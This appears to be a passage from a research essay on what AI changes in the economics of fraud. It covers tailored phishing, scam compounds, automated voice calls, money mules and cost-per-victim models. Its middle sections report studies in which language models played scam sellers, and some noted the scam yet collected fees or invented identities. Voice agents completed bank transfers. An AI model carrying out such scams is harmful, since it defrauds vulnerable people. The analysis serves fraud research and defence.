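Mistakes in personal details can weaken a message. In their comments, the Brigham Young participants mentioned personal relevance 329 times, and in 109 of those cases it counted against the email. One email told a participant to bring lesson plans, and the participant replied, "I don't do lesson plans". Another named an events coordination team that the participant's workplace didn't have. The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so the model probably made up these details to fill out the story.

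Some mismatches concerned how the message was sent, not the facts about the person. Of 62 comments about the means of communication, 58 were negative, for example because a colleague would have shared the document in Microsoft Teams instead of emailing a link. A public profile seldom reveals how colleagues communicate.

The Instagram panel's ratings support the same conclusion, at least for vagueness, the only such fault that strangers could notice. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* reports that seven of the ten most suspicious AI drafts had weak personalization, compared with two of the ten least suspicious.

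The only live evidence on errors comes from Maroni's small test. None of the five students addressed by the wrong name clicked, but this proves little because there was a 12% chance of that even at the other students' click rate. The email's topic gave a clearer result. Of the 14 students whose email matched something on their social media pages, 7 clicked, compared with 1 of the 14 whose email didn't. The gap may not all be due to the topic, since the students whom the program understood correctly may differ in other ways, such as having more information online.

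Errors are common when the search starts from an email address alone. When Maroni tested the program on people whose accounts she knew, it matched the target to a stranger's page in about 15% of cases on LinkedIn, 38% on Instagram and 48% on Facebook. The topic it chose suited the real person only half the time.

A small example shows how much this costs an offender. Suppose 6% of people click on a generic email, 15% on a tailored email with correct details, and 1% on a tailored email with wrong ones. These rates are invented. If *e* is the share of emails with wrong details, the overall click rate is

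$$p = (1-e)\times 15\% + e\times 1\%$$

| Emails with wrong details | Click rate | Gain over the generic email |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 9.0 points |
| 4% | 14.4% | 8.4 points |
| 25% | 11.5% | 5.5 points |
| 50% | 8.0% | 2.0 points |
| 64% | 6.0% | None |

Errors hardly matter at the 4% rate that Heiding and colleagues found among volunteers who were easy to research, but at the 50% rate in Maroni's test, they eliminate more than three quarters of the gain from personal detail.

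Each added fact makes an error more likely. If each fact has a 5% chance of being wrong, an email with ten facts contains an error 40% of the time. With the rates above, an email with one fact gets 14.3% of people to click. To do as well, an email with ten facts would need 23% of people to click when all ten are right. The Brigham Young results suggest that most extra facts add much less than that.

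### Whether posting more makes a person easier to defraud

Czybik and colleagues needed some online information about a person to tailor an email, but they found no sign that more information made people more likely to click. They concluded that a large public presence is not necessarily a weakness in itself. This fits the Instagram researchers' estimate that 10 to 15 posts are enough for a general picture of a person. For clicks, the evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the usual advice that the more people post, the easier they are to defraud.

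But long profiles in Braunschweig were mostly professional, and an offender is more likely to learn of a private emergency from ten more personal posts than from ten more publications on a staff page. The kind of fact seems to matter more than the number. In a pilot by the Brigham Young group, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024), *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, 25 people ranked text messages about their jobs, their hobbies and things they owned and had posted about, and found the ones about jobs the most convincing.

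Click rates also don't measure how offenders choose their targets. Someone who is more visible online may receive more attempts, and, as Herley argued, someone whose posts suggest they have money may be worth more effort even if they are no more likely to click on any one message.

Posting less would not have helped Dana much. The fake recruiter needed only her post about the closed warehouse, which she had published so that recruiters would find her.

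## From a click to a payment: conversation, voice and moving the money

Dana had not lost anything when she opened the fake recruiter's link. The recruiter still had to answer her questions for a week, ask for the fee, and receive it in an account that no bank had frozen. People drop out at each of these steps, and sometimes someone else stops the payment, as when the retired physician's bank blocked the $200 charge. Most phishing experiments end at the click, so they leave out the scammer's work after it, which is the *h* in the cost formulas.

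### How a long scam divides the work

Gressel and colleagues' interviews with 145 insiders show how romance-baiting operations organize this work. The insiders were 115 low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 more senior people such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

In the first of three stages, junior workers send casual messages to large numbers of strangers and sort the people who reply. One survivor said workers had to learn each person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. Workers dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. These scams are highly personalized, but the victims supply the facts themselves. A profile built from public posts could replace some of the questions, but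 only a conversation shows whether someone will keep replying.

The second stage is weeks or months of friendly messages. In the third, a senior specialist persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment site and presses for larger sums. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The tools cost much less. One survivor had heard that a copy of an investment site, with its source code, cost a little over $200, and social media profiles set up with purchased identity documents cost $70 to $100.

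Language models could replace the most workers in the first two stages, which occupied 87% of the staff. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish and translate messages and to draft replies. Fewer than 35% described experiments such as one worker running several chats at once with a model's help. Nobody reported a model running the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

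A rough calculation with invented volumes makes this believable. Suppose a worker keeps 30 chats going and sends 20 messages a day in each. For every message, a model has to process its instructions and the recent conversation, about 3,000 tokens. At the GPT-4 rates used earlier for the Instagram emails, each message costs about 3 cents, and a month of the worker's messages costs about $560. An operation that holds its workers captive may well spend less than that on each of them. But many current models cost less than a tenth as much, so the monthly total would be $56 or less. The obstacle that insiders described in 2024 and 2025 has probably shrunk a great deal since then.

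Insiders consistently described the final stage as too important to automate. If a victim might lose $50,000, a specialist who raises the chance of payment by one percentage point adds $500 in expected revenue. Cheaper conversation doesn't reduce that gain, so people may keep handling this stage long after software has taken over the chat.

### A week of chat with a model

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust. They recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person the researchers had trained for six hours in scammers' tactics. The other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the volunteers didn't know one was software. On the last day,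 each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. Ten of them (reported as 46%) did what the model asked, and four (18%) did what the human asked. The 22 also gave the model higher trust scores, by a margin that chance would produce less than 1% of the time, and sent it 70–80% of their messages. Several praised it as a good listener.

The result on trust is fairly convincing for such a small group, but the result on the app is weaker. Chance would produce a gap that large about 18% of the time if none of the four people who complied with the human also complied with the model, and 3% of the time if all four did. The human also recommended a puzzle game while the model recommended a productivity tool, and they gave different reasons for installing them.

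The human partners lacked a real scammer's months of practice, so a scam compound's best workers might have done better. The volunteers had also agreed to talk every day, while real targets can stop replying at any time. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending money, and the researchers say the 46% figure doesn't predict financial losses.

The program got its personal facts about each volunteer from the conversation, as scammers in the compounds do, rather than from a starting profile. It summarized each day's chat and used the summaries on later days. It sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself again, but a simple excuse was enough to smooth over the mistake. An error probably matters much more in a stranger's first message, as in Maroni's small test, than after several days of friendly chat.

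### A short chat about a delivery fee

Many frauds need only a few messages. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, studied one in which a seller offers free furniture on a marketplace site, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. She gave ten current models a plain description of the seller's task. A second copy of each model played the buyer, with one of four temperaments ranging from credulous to guarded.

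The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn. Running both sides of every conversation cost $18.12, or 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. With the four cheapest models, the cost per payment was less than half a cent. The fee in the scam was $70, or $35 in advance if the buyer hesitated.

Models told to want the furniture and to expect a simulation played the buyers, so the 61% doesn't estimate how often real people would pay. The price is better evidence, because an offender would pay only for the seller's side. Conversations with real people would last longer, but even at a hundred times the price they would cost $1.50 each.

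The models differed widely in whether they would carry out the scam. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 let the buyer pay on delivery in most of its conversations, which prevented the theft. In 133 conversations, the seller model noted a possible scam in its reasoning or messages and the buyer still paid. Refusals by some models don't stop an offender from using another, such as Kimi K3, which got paid in 99 of its 120 conversations.

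The sellers had no facts about the buyers. Guarded buyers paid in 21% of the conversations in which the model complied, compared with 87–92% for other buyers. They wanted some sign that the seller was a real person they could find again, so some models invented a name and phone number. This suggests that facts about the person the scammer pretends to be may sometimes matter more than facts about the victim.

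### Phone calls

A human caller can talk to only one person at a time, so automation could save more on phone scams than on email. Two teams tested this in 2024. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, checked whether software could carry out the actions a phone scam requires. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested whether it could talk people into giving up secrets. In 2026, Heiding and colleagues added their survey on scam calls. The three studies counted very different things as success:

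| Study | Who the software spoke to | What counted as success | Success rate | Facts about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Researchers playing a credulous victim | Completing the theft or the login | 9 of 25 (36%) | None |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | 240 paid participants playing a company secretary | Getting an invented secret | 124 of 240 (52%) | First name |
| Heiding and colleagues | Nobody; participants judged a recording or transcript | Participant would or might comply | 16.5% | None |

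Fang and colleagues ran five scams five times each with GPT-4o, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. The victim in these tests believed everything, so that rate measures only whether the software could carry out the scam. Many of the failures happened because the software misheard a username or password. The hardest scam, a transfer out of a real bank account, worked once in five attempts and took 26 actions in about three minutes.

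A successful call cost less than $0.75 on average, and the bank transfer cost $2.51, not counting failed calls. If each of the four failed bank calls cost as much as the successful one, a successful transfer cost about $12.50, which is still little compared with what a thief could take from an account. The voice systems of 2026 should make far fewer speech-recognition errors.

Figueiredo and colleagues phoned each participant three times, and one of the three callers tried to get a secret, such as a password. With no warning, 46 of 60 participants gave up the secret. When the researchers had warned them that the company had already suffered this kind of attack, 20 of 60 did. The malicious calls cost an average of $0.39 each, mostly for generating the voice, so each secret obtained cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

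Participants were protecting made-up secrets and playing a role that involved being helpful on the phone, so real employees would probably be more careful. The study also had no human callers for comparison. However, 82% of participants said afterwards that they had recognized the caller as software immediately or after a few exchanges. So at least a third of all participants must have given up the secret despite recognizing this, unless some only thought so in hindsight. People deal with automated callers from real companies all the time, so recognizing one may not make them suspicious.

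The survey by Heiding and colleagues tested newer voices, and some, especially one from the company Sesame, seemed about as human as real callers. A caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else the researchers measured. The highest compliance rate, 36%, came from a scenario about a relative in distress. These figures include people who were unsure, so they overstate how many would pay.

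The researchers also estimated that a human caller paid American wages would lose the operation $27 an hour. Three of the six voice systems would make $1 to $3 an hour, and the other three would lose money. This comparison favors the software, though, because many scam call centers operate where wages are far lower. If the researchers used the same American wage as in their email study, $34.55 an hour, then a caller brings in about $7.50 an hour before wages. At the researchers' worldwide average wage of $2.25 an hour, the operation would make a profit of about $5 an hour from that caller, more than from any of the voice systems. This fits what insiders said about trafficked workers costing less than models.

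Software has an advantage over human callers in volume. The researchers estimated that building a calling system costs about $16,000. One line calling nonstop would take 226 to 655 days to earn that back, but a hundred lines could do it in two to seven days if there are enough people to call. Adding a hundred human callers means recruiting, housing and supervising them.

None of these experiments used facts about a person's life beyond a first name. A scammer could personalize a call much more strongly by cloning a relative's voice from a posted video. *It Really Worked!* describes a test of such calls, with a familiar voice and a trusted caller ID, on seven pairs of relatives or friends. The researchers wanted to learn how people experienced the calls, and 14 people are too few for a useful success rate.

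### Receiving and moving the money

After the call or the chat, the offender needs an account to receive the money and a way to get it out before a bank or the victim reacts. According to *Following the Fraud*, a study by the British think tank RUSI, money sometimes stays in a money mule's account for no more than 15 minutes, so someone has to be ready to pass it on when it arrives.

Each mule can handle only one or two payments, so an offender with 50 mules can collect from at most 100 victims, even if the software persuades 10,000. Florêncio and Herley concluded in a 2010 paper, quoted in a report on mules by the consultancy We Fight Fraud, that the only effective way to reduce online fraud was to make mules harder to recruit.

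Mules usually work for a share of the money. Recorded Future (2021), a security company, found criminals recruiting them on English, Russian, Spanish and Portuguese forums and channels, offering, for example, a percentage of whatever passed through the mule's account. Ifrim (2026), writing for the payments news site The Paypers, describes the commission as a small percentage. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, moving a $1,000 payment would cost $100, several thousand times the price of a conversation in Squire's test. Cheaper models don't reduce that commission, so its share of the offender's costs grows as the other steps get cheaper.

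Offenders also have to avoid revealing their accounts to people who will report them. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model poses as a victim in long scams. To keep real scammers talking, it had to get past a series of "milestones" in their routine. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models this as a game in which the scammer keeps updating an estimate of whether the other person is a real victim. Screening lets the scammer drop bad prospects early and avoid exposing fragile infrastructure, but each extra check makes the conversation longer. Language models make long conversations cheap, so offenders who use them can run more checks, which may help protect their accounts.

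The shortage of mules also limits scammers less than it did in 2010. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. Spokoyny and colleagues appear to cite the same estimate as a measure of public losses rather than laundered money. Either way, large operations have found ways to move very large sums. RUSI expects tighter checks by banks and payment firms to push more criminals away from ordinary bank transfers. The shortage probably matters most for small offenders whose victims pay from a bank account and would not know how to buy cryptocurrency.

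AI may also make mules easier to find. Ifrim reports in the trade press that recruitment has shifted to automated, high-volume systems that use AI-driven bots, but she gives no data on how many mules they recruit. Still, a job offer is a natural way to recruit someone, and a language model can write one for a few cents. A scammer could also have used Dana's post about the closed warehouse to recruit her as a mule. The fake recruiter could have skipped the background check and offered her a part-time job processing payments from home, and she might have laundered another victim's money without knowing it.

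## Working out the cost per victim

Even at four cents an email, the cost per victim can be high if few people click and fewer pay. It depends on message costs, click rates, follow-up and how many people end up paying, and the experiments have measured only the first two. To estimate an offender's hourly earnings, Heiding and colleagues took the missing figures from other sources. They concluded that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable, but that number depends heavily on the figures they borrowed.

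### The profit model

The model treats phishing as a job that competes with an honest one. The expected takings from one email are *p·q·m*. Subtract *C*, the money spent on that email, divide by *t*, the hours of human work it took, and subtract *w*, the hourly wage the offender gave up:

$$\text{profit per hour} = \frac{p\,q\,m - C}{t} - w$$

(The paper prints the cost as *wt − C*, but its table comes out right only with *wt + C*.) Heiding and colleagues took the click rates from their 2024 volunteers and chose the other inputs as follows:

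- Takings per victim are $136, an industry estimate.
- The conversion rate is 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9%. These are the rates at which legitimate marketing turns clicks into sales in real estate (the worst industry), in the median industry, and in food and beverages (the best).
- The wage is $34.55 an hour, the US average, or $2.25, the world average.
- Sending costs one cent per email, because a $1 domain lasts for about 100 emails before spam filters block it. The AI emails cost another four cents each.
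- Each email takes 30 minutes of an expert's time, 15 minutes for the generic control email, and one minute when the tool does everything.

With the middle conversion rate and the US wage, the automated emails earn:

$$\frac{136 \times 0.5385 \times 0.0235 - 0.05}{1/60} - 34.55 = 60 \times 1.671 - 34.55 \approx \$65.70$$

Each hour, the offender sends 60 emails, takes in about $103, spends $3 on domains and models, and gives up $34.55 in wages. Under the same assumptions, sending the expert's emails loses $31.10 an hour.

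These inputs imply that one automated email in 79 produces a paying victim, which seems very high. The generic email would produce one in 369, compared with one purchase per 12 million emails in the Storm pharmacy campaign of 2008. Mail filters and uninterested recipients explain much of that gap. But only 28 of the 10,522 people who reached Storm's shop tried to buy, and that 0.27% is less than half the lowest conversion rate in the model. Buying pills differs from falling for a fraud, but Storm's rate is at least a measurement from an illegitimate business.

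### Where "up to 50 times" comes from

Heiding and colleagues never show how they got the figure of 50. At the US wage there is no ratio to take, because the expert loses money at every conversion rate. At the world-average wage, their inputs give:

| Conversion rate | Expert, profit per hour | Automated, profit per hour | Expert, profit per target | Automated, profit per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
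| 0.6% | −$1.40 | $21.10 | −$0.69 | $0.35 |
| 2.35% | $1.20 | $98.00 | $0.60 | $1.63 |
| 7.9% | $9.40 | $341.90 | $4.68 | $5.70 |

The hourly ratio is 82 at the middle rate and 36 at the high one. The figure of 50 probably dates from the 2024 version of the paper, in which Heiding and colleagues used a Russian wage of $5.47 as the low one. In that version, the expert made a profit in only one case, earning $6.10 an hour compared with $338.60 for the automated emails, a ratio of about 55. The published version uses a different wage but still gives 50 as its headline figure.

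Automation raises profit per person contacted only 2.7-fold at the middle rate and 1.2-fold at the high one. Most of the hourly advantage comes from the tool contacting 60 people in the time the expert contacts two. The hourly advantage matters to an offender with plenty of targets and little time, but one with a fixed list cares about profit per target.

The hourly profit of $98 is also sensitive to the assumption that each email takes one minute of human time. At half a minute, the profit becomes $198 per hour, and it grows without limit as the time approaches zero. Hourly profit is therefore a poor measure for work that takes almost no human time, and elsewhere the paper treats full automation as taking none.

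The 30 minutes for the expert is a stranger choice. The expert wrote one text for the whole group of 24, but the model counts half an hour for each copy. The writing actually took 75 seconds per recipient, which raises the expert's profit at the world-average wage from $1.20 to about $80 an hour. With 30 recipients it would be $101, slightly more than the automated tool earns. A different audience would need a new text, but that would add only half an hour for the whole audience. The model also counts 15 minutes per recipient for the generic email, a piece of spam that needed adapting only once.

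But the tool also has to be built, which Heiding and colleagues estimate takes 260 hours at $62 an hour, a machine-learning engineer's wage, or $16,120. If the offender's own time is valued at the world-average wage, the tool breaks even after 2,832 targets at the high conversion rate, 9,878 at the middle one and 45,860 at the low one. Calculations from their table show the tool becoming more profitable than the human expert at about 15,500 targets for all three rates, not at around 5,000 as they write. At the middle rate, the tool is still losing money at 5,000 targets, while the expert is making a small profit.

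The model also leaves out follow-up time and puts no price on the risk of arrest. The paper cites an earlier simulation in which phishing was generally so unprofitable that only people with a strong taste for risk would do it.

### The same sum with people who had not volunteered

The 2024 volunteers clicked far more often than the employees in Braunschweig did, so the field experiment gives a more sober estimate. It also provides both the click rate and the production cost for four kinds of message. For an automated email, the cost is three cents for research and writing plus one cent for sending. With the middle conversion rate and no follow-up cost:

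$$\text{cost per victim} = \frac{0.03 + 0.01}{0.0997 \times 0.0235} \approx \$17$$

A handmade email costs the same cent plus seven minutes of labour, which is how long Czybik and colleagues spent on each one, and the generic email costs only the cent. The table uses the click rate per message sent. For the generic email, that is the rate for the handwritten version, which did slightly better than the other.

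| Message | Cost per message | Click rate | Cost per victim | Profit per target at $136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by hand, US wage | $4.04 | 24.0% | $716 | −$3.27 |
| Tailored by hand, world-average wage | $0.27 | 24.0% | $48 | $0.49 |
| Tailored automatically | $0.04 | 10.0% | $17 | $0.28 |
| Generic | $0.01 | 3.6% | $12 | $0.11 |

(Click rates per message delivered would give about $710, $48, $16 and $10.)

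Automation cuts the cost per victim of a tailored email 42-fold for an offender who would otherwise pay American wages, but less than 3-fold for one who would otherwise pay the world average. The conversion rate cancels, so it doesn't affect either ratio. The smaller figure probably describes more actual fraud, since a lot of it comes from places where labour is cheap. Without automation, the US-wage offender in the first row would lose money, spending $716 to take $136. Automation makes tailored phishing profitable for that offender.

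The generic email is still cheaper per victim. With $1,000 and an unlimited supply of addresses, an offender could send 100,000 generic emails and expect about 86 victims, or send 25,000 tailored ones and expect about 59. But when the list of addresses is limited, tailored emails earn more per person, 28 cents compared with 11 cents.

By that measure, tailoring emails by hand at the low wage does best, but it is slow. At seven minutes per email, one person would need about 470 hours to cover the 4,010 employees the researchers could find online, while the software took 50 hours.

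Here too, the $16,120 development cost has to be recovered. At 28 cents per target, that takes about 58,000 people, or the findable staff of more than fourteen universities the size of Braunschweig. The development estimate is probably far too high for 2026, because AI coding assistants would do much of the building, and 260 hours of labour costs $585 at the world-average wage.

### Adding two dollars of follow-up

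The calculation so far assumes that the offender has no costs after the click. Suppose instead that each person who clicks costs the offender $2 on average. This figure is invented, and would pay for 53 minutes of work at the world-average wage or three and a half minutes at the American one.

At a conversion rate of 2.35%, the offender has to follow up about 43 clicks to find one person who pays. This adds $85 to the cost per victim, regardless of how the message was produced.

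| Message | Cost per victim, no follow-up | Cost per victim, $2 per click | Profit per target, $2 per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by hand, US wage | $716 | $802 | −$3.75 |
| Tailored by hand, world-average wage | $48 | $133 | $0.01 |
| Tailored automatically | $17 | $102 | $0.08 |
| Generic | $12 | $97 | $0.03 |

The 42-fold saving shrinks to 8-fold, and the 3-fold saving to 1.3-fold. Follow-up now makes up five sixths of the cost per victim of the automated method, and the model's price doesn't affect it. Hand tailoring at the low wage goes from being the most profitable method to roughly breaking even, because it produces the most clicks per person contacted, and each click needs follow-up. If follow-up cost $3.20 per click, no method would make money, since the average click is worth only that much (2.35% of $136).

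The same $2 has a similar effect in the Heiding model. If the offender pays someone else to handle the clicks, the $65.70 an hour in the worked example falls to $1.09.

Software could bring the follow-up cost down again. Researchers placed scam phone calls to people playing a company secretary, and each call cost 39 cents. At that price, follow-up would add $17 per victim, the same as the cost of the automated messages. Squire's simulated conversations about a delivery fee cost 1.5 cents each, which would add 64 cents per victim, although conversations with real people would take longer.

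For an offender paying world-average wages, automating the messages cuts the cost per victim from $133 to $102. Replacing the $2 of human follow-up with a 39-cent automated call cuts it further, to $34. The second saving is more than twice as large, but it depends on the big assumption that software would persuade as many people as a human would. On these numbers, Schneier and Raghavan were right in 2023 to worry more about the follow-up conversation than the initial email.

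### With the like-for-like click rate

In the fair comparison from Braunschweig, which counts only people with public information, the two generic emails together had a click rate of 5.3% per message sent, not 3.6%. At that rate, the cost per victim for generic emails drops from $12 to $8, and the profit per target rises from 11 cents to 16 cents.

Tailoring still earns more per person on a limited list, but the advantage narrows from 17 cents to 12. Across the university's 4,010 findable employees, automated tailored emails would be expected to produce nine or ten victims, compared with five from generic emails. At $136 per victim, tailoring would add about $470 in expected profit before follow-up costs, or about $100 with $2 of follow-up per click.

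The like-for-like rate is uncertain, and tailoring might have raised clicks by as little as a factor of 1.2. In that case, tailoring earns about two cents more profit per target than sending everyone the same email if follow-up is free, and a cent less if follow-up costs $2.

The comparison also depends on the three-cent price of research and writing. If that price fell below about 0.9 cents, automated tailoring would beat generic mail even on cost per victim. The drafting price in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, $0.002 to $0.004, is already below that, but it leaves out the research, which was about two thirds of the cost in Braunschweig. Cheaper models may well have closed the gap since. But the threshold falls as sending gets cheaper. If an offender could send an email for a tenth of a cent, research and writing would have to cost less than about 0.09 cents for tailoring to have the lower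 cost per victim.

### What a victim is worth

The $136 figure deserves more skepticism than it has received. Heiding and colleagues took it from a web page of industry statistics and describe it as deliberately conservative. It very likely originated in the FBI's *2022 Internet Crime Report*, which lists 323,972 phishing complaints for 2021 and losses of $44,213,707, or $136.47 per complaint.

If so, the $136 is an average over everyone who complained about phishing, including people who reported a suspicious email but lost nothing. The model needs the average among people who lost money, which must be higher. Multiplying $136 by a conversion rate accounts twice for the people who didn't pay.

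The category is also narrow, because the FBI counts fraud by type and a scam that began with a phishing email may end up under another heading. Dana's case would probably count as employment fraud, for which the average loss in the same 2021 figures was about $3,100 per complaint. The average was $39,000 for romance fraud and $120,000 for business email compromise, in which the offender tricks a company into sending a payment. Typical losses in these categories are probably smaller, since people are more likely to report large losses.

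The phishing figure has changed as well. In *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025*, Strozniak (2026) reports 191,561 complaints and $215 million in losses, or about $1,120 per complaint. The category now includes spoofing, meaning forged sender details. Combining phishing and spoofing for 2021 gives an average of $369, so the average has roughly tripled in four years. For all online crime, the 2025 average was $20,699, according to IC3 (2026), the FBI's complaint center.

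Larger payoffs change which method wins. With free follow-up and the middle conversion rate, profit per target looks like this:

| Message | $136 per victim | $1,120 per victim | $3,100 per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by hand, US wage | −$3.27 | $2.28 | $13.44 |
| Tailored by hand, world-average wage | $0.49 | $6.04 | $17.21 |
| Tailored automatically | $0.28 | $2.58 | $7.22 |
| Generic | $0.11 | $0.95 | $2.65 |

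When a victim yields more than about $1,200, tailoring messages by hand earns more per target than using the software, even at American wages, because the higher click rate outweighs a few dollars of labour. The 24% click rate is for a phishing expert and the 10% rate is for small models from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed, which would raise the threshold. The table still shows why cheap messages matter most in the middle of the market. Even four cents per target is too much when a victim yields very little, and careful human work was already affordable when a victim yields tens of thousands of dollars.

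Takings scale in proportion to the payoff, but profits do not, because the costs stay the same. Heiding and colleagues say that profits do scale this way, and that a different payoff would therefore change the size of the results but not the ranking of the methods. They suggest that the payoff could be as low as $10. At that payoff and the lowest conversion rate, an automated email loses money, since it costs five cents and brings in three cents on average.

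### The inputs nobody has measured

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), by the same group, avoided some of these guesses by calculating how much an offender would have to take from each successful attack to cover the time spent. This amount is effectively a cost per victim, and calculating it doesn't require an estimate of the payoff. It does require a success rate, and for a fully automated attack the paper assumed 66%, the result of its own experiment with traditional spear phishing. That experiment counted clicks, so if the assumed rate does too, it doesn't measure how many people pay.

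The conversion rate is the most serious gap. The cost per victim of an automated scam falls from $67 at a conversion rate of 0.6% to $5 at 7.9%. At Storm's rate of 0.27%, it is about $150, more than the $136 each victim would bring in. Heiding and colleagues think the true rate could be higher or lower, because people who fall for the first deception may be more vulnerable to the next, or they may notice something wrong once the page opens.

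Every calculation here also gives all four messages the same conversion rate, a simplification that is probably wrong. Someone who opens an email about their own research may trust the sender more than someone who opens a password reset, and so be more likely to pay. If people who clicked on tailored emails paid about twice as often as people who clicked on generic ones, tailoring would match generic mail on cost per victim even at the like-for-like click rate. But a convincing email may also bring in careful people who back out later, as Herley argued about the Nigerian letters. The model also assumes that how easily people fall for a scam is unrelated to how much money they have.

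Nobody has a good figure for what it costs an offender to follow up a click. The interviews with people from the scam compounds describe who does that work but not its cost per target, and the automated conversations were with volunteers, paid participants or other models. The one-cent figure for sending is also rough, since it combines marketers' advice about how many emails a domain can send with the price of a cheap domain.

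An offender who kept records would know most of these numbers. Banks that see the payments and police who seize the chat logs would know some of them. Heiding and colleagues say estimates are lacking partly because law enforcement shares so little of this material.

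## What surveys show about scams that exploit crises

Scammers don't disclose their costs, but researchers can ask victims what was happening in their lives when they were contacted. In one large American survey, people who had lost money to a scam reported twice as many stressful events as people who had not. It is much less clear whether scammers found these victims through their posts.

### Public and private crises

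A public crisis, such as an epidemic, a flood, a wildfire or a jump in energy prices, affects many people at once and is widely known. Strangers learn of a private crisis in one household, such as an illness, a death, a lost pet or a lost job, only if somebody mentions it, often in a post asking for sympathy, work or money.

An offender who exploits a public crisis has to do almost no research. *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams* defines a COVID scam as a dishonest scheme with a COVID cover story, such as exposure to the virus, a protective product or a relief payment. In 2020, any of these stories could apply to nearly everyone. After a storm, an offender only needs to know which towns it hit.

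Private crises are harder to exploit because a given story suits few people at any one time. Suppose one adult in 500 lost a job last week (an invented figure). Emailing fake vacancies at random, at one cent each, would cost $5 for every newly unemployed person reached. Researching all 500 people at four cents each would cost $20, so automated research makes sense mainly for people who have already identified themselves, as Dana did when she wrote that she was looking for work.

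Once an offender finds a post about a crisis, it is more useful than a post about a hobby. SNAP_R, the 2016 program that wrote phishing posts on Twitter, could detect that someone liked cats, but a cat lover has no particular reason to hear from a stranger today or to pay one. Someone who has just lost a job expects messages from unknown recruiters. A widow expects letters from banks and insurers she has never dealt with, and the owner of a lost dog hopes a stranger will call. The crisis gives a plausible reason for both the contact and the request. It also makes the timing plausible, since the same message would look odd a year later.

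A person in crisis may also be less able to judge a scam message. AARP, an American membership organization for people over 50, quotes a man convicted of investment fraud who asked targets for their life stories until he found a painful subject, then kept returning to it with lines like "Tell me more about your husband's illness." A public post would have given him that subject before the first call.

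In the cost formulas, the story and its timing should raise the click rate, and distress may raise the conversion rate. The amount taken may rise or fall. A bereaved person may have just received an insurance payment, while Dana has less to lose than when she was employed. Fundraising appeals work differently, because an offender can copy a sick person's appeal and take money from donors rather than from the person who posted it.

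### The AARP survey

*A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022) summarizes that survey, which AARP commissioned. The researchers screened more than 9,000 American adults of all ages, asking about 26 common scams, and 15% said they had lost money to one in the past year. They then questioned 3,280 people in more depth, of whom 1,085 had lost money and 2,195 had encountered a scam without losing any.

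The victims reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 for the others. They also reported 58% more encounters with scams (about 11 versus 7), stronger emotions during those encounters, and less family support.

The 15% seems to be a share of the people who had encountered a scam. AARP estimated that 229 million people, or nine in ten adults, had encountered a scam and that 33 million were victims. The victims were therefore 14% of those who had encountered a scam and 13% of all adults. AARP (2021) described the losses as happening in 2020, but according to Public News Service (2021), the fieldwork took place in July 2021 and the questions covered the previous 12 months.

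The chance of losing money varied widely by type of scam. Seventy percent of adults had heard from someone claiming that their car warranty was about to expire, but fewer than 3% of those adults lost money. Nearly a quarter of people who encountered scams about immigration papers or other legal help lost money, as did 12% of those who encountered romance scams and 11% of those who encountered miracle cures. People who need legal help or a cure are often in a private crisis, so these rates suggest that a scam works better when it fits the target's situation. They don't show that the offender knew about the situation, because a person looking for an immigration adviser may find the scam on their own.

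An earlier AARP survey of 11,000 adults had similar results. Victims of online fraud had experienced 53% more negative life events than non-victims and were twice as likely to have lost a job, according to TODAY, the American news program. AARP ran both surveys and relied on people's memories in both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

### Why victims report more stress

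AARP's explanation is that coping with a stressful event takes up mental capacity that a person could otherwise use to spot fraud. Other research offers some support for this. Sur, DeLiema and Brown (2021), in *Contextual and Social Predictors of Scam Susceptibility and Fraud Victimization*, found that older adults with consistently high well-being and little loneliness were less susceptible to scams, although the effects were small. There is also a hint in the Office for National Statistics (ONS) crime survey for England and Wales. In the year to March 2022, tenants in social housing, who tend to have low incomes, were less likely than homeowners to receive a phishing message (36% against 52%), but those who received one were more likely to reply or click (7% against 3%).

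Another possibility is that scammers simply contact stressed people more often. The gap in encounters looks like evidence for this, but it would probably appear even if stress made no difference. Somebody who encounters 20 scams has more chances to lose money than somebody who encounters two, so any group of victims will contain an unusual number of people with many encounters. If every encounter carries the same small risk, the average among victims is

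$$\text{average for victims} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where *μ* is the average number of encounters for everyone and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies from person to person. Weighting the AARP groups by their share of the population gives a *μ* of about 7.6. The victims' average of 11 then follows if *σ* is about 5, which is quite believable for a count that can run from 0 to 26.

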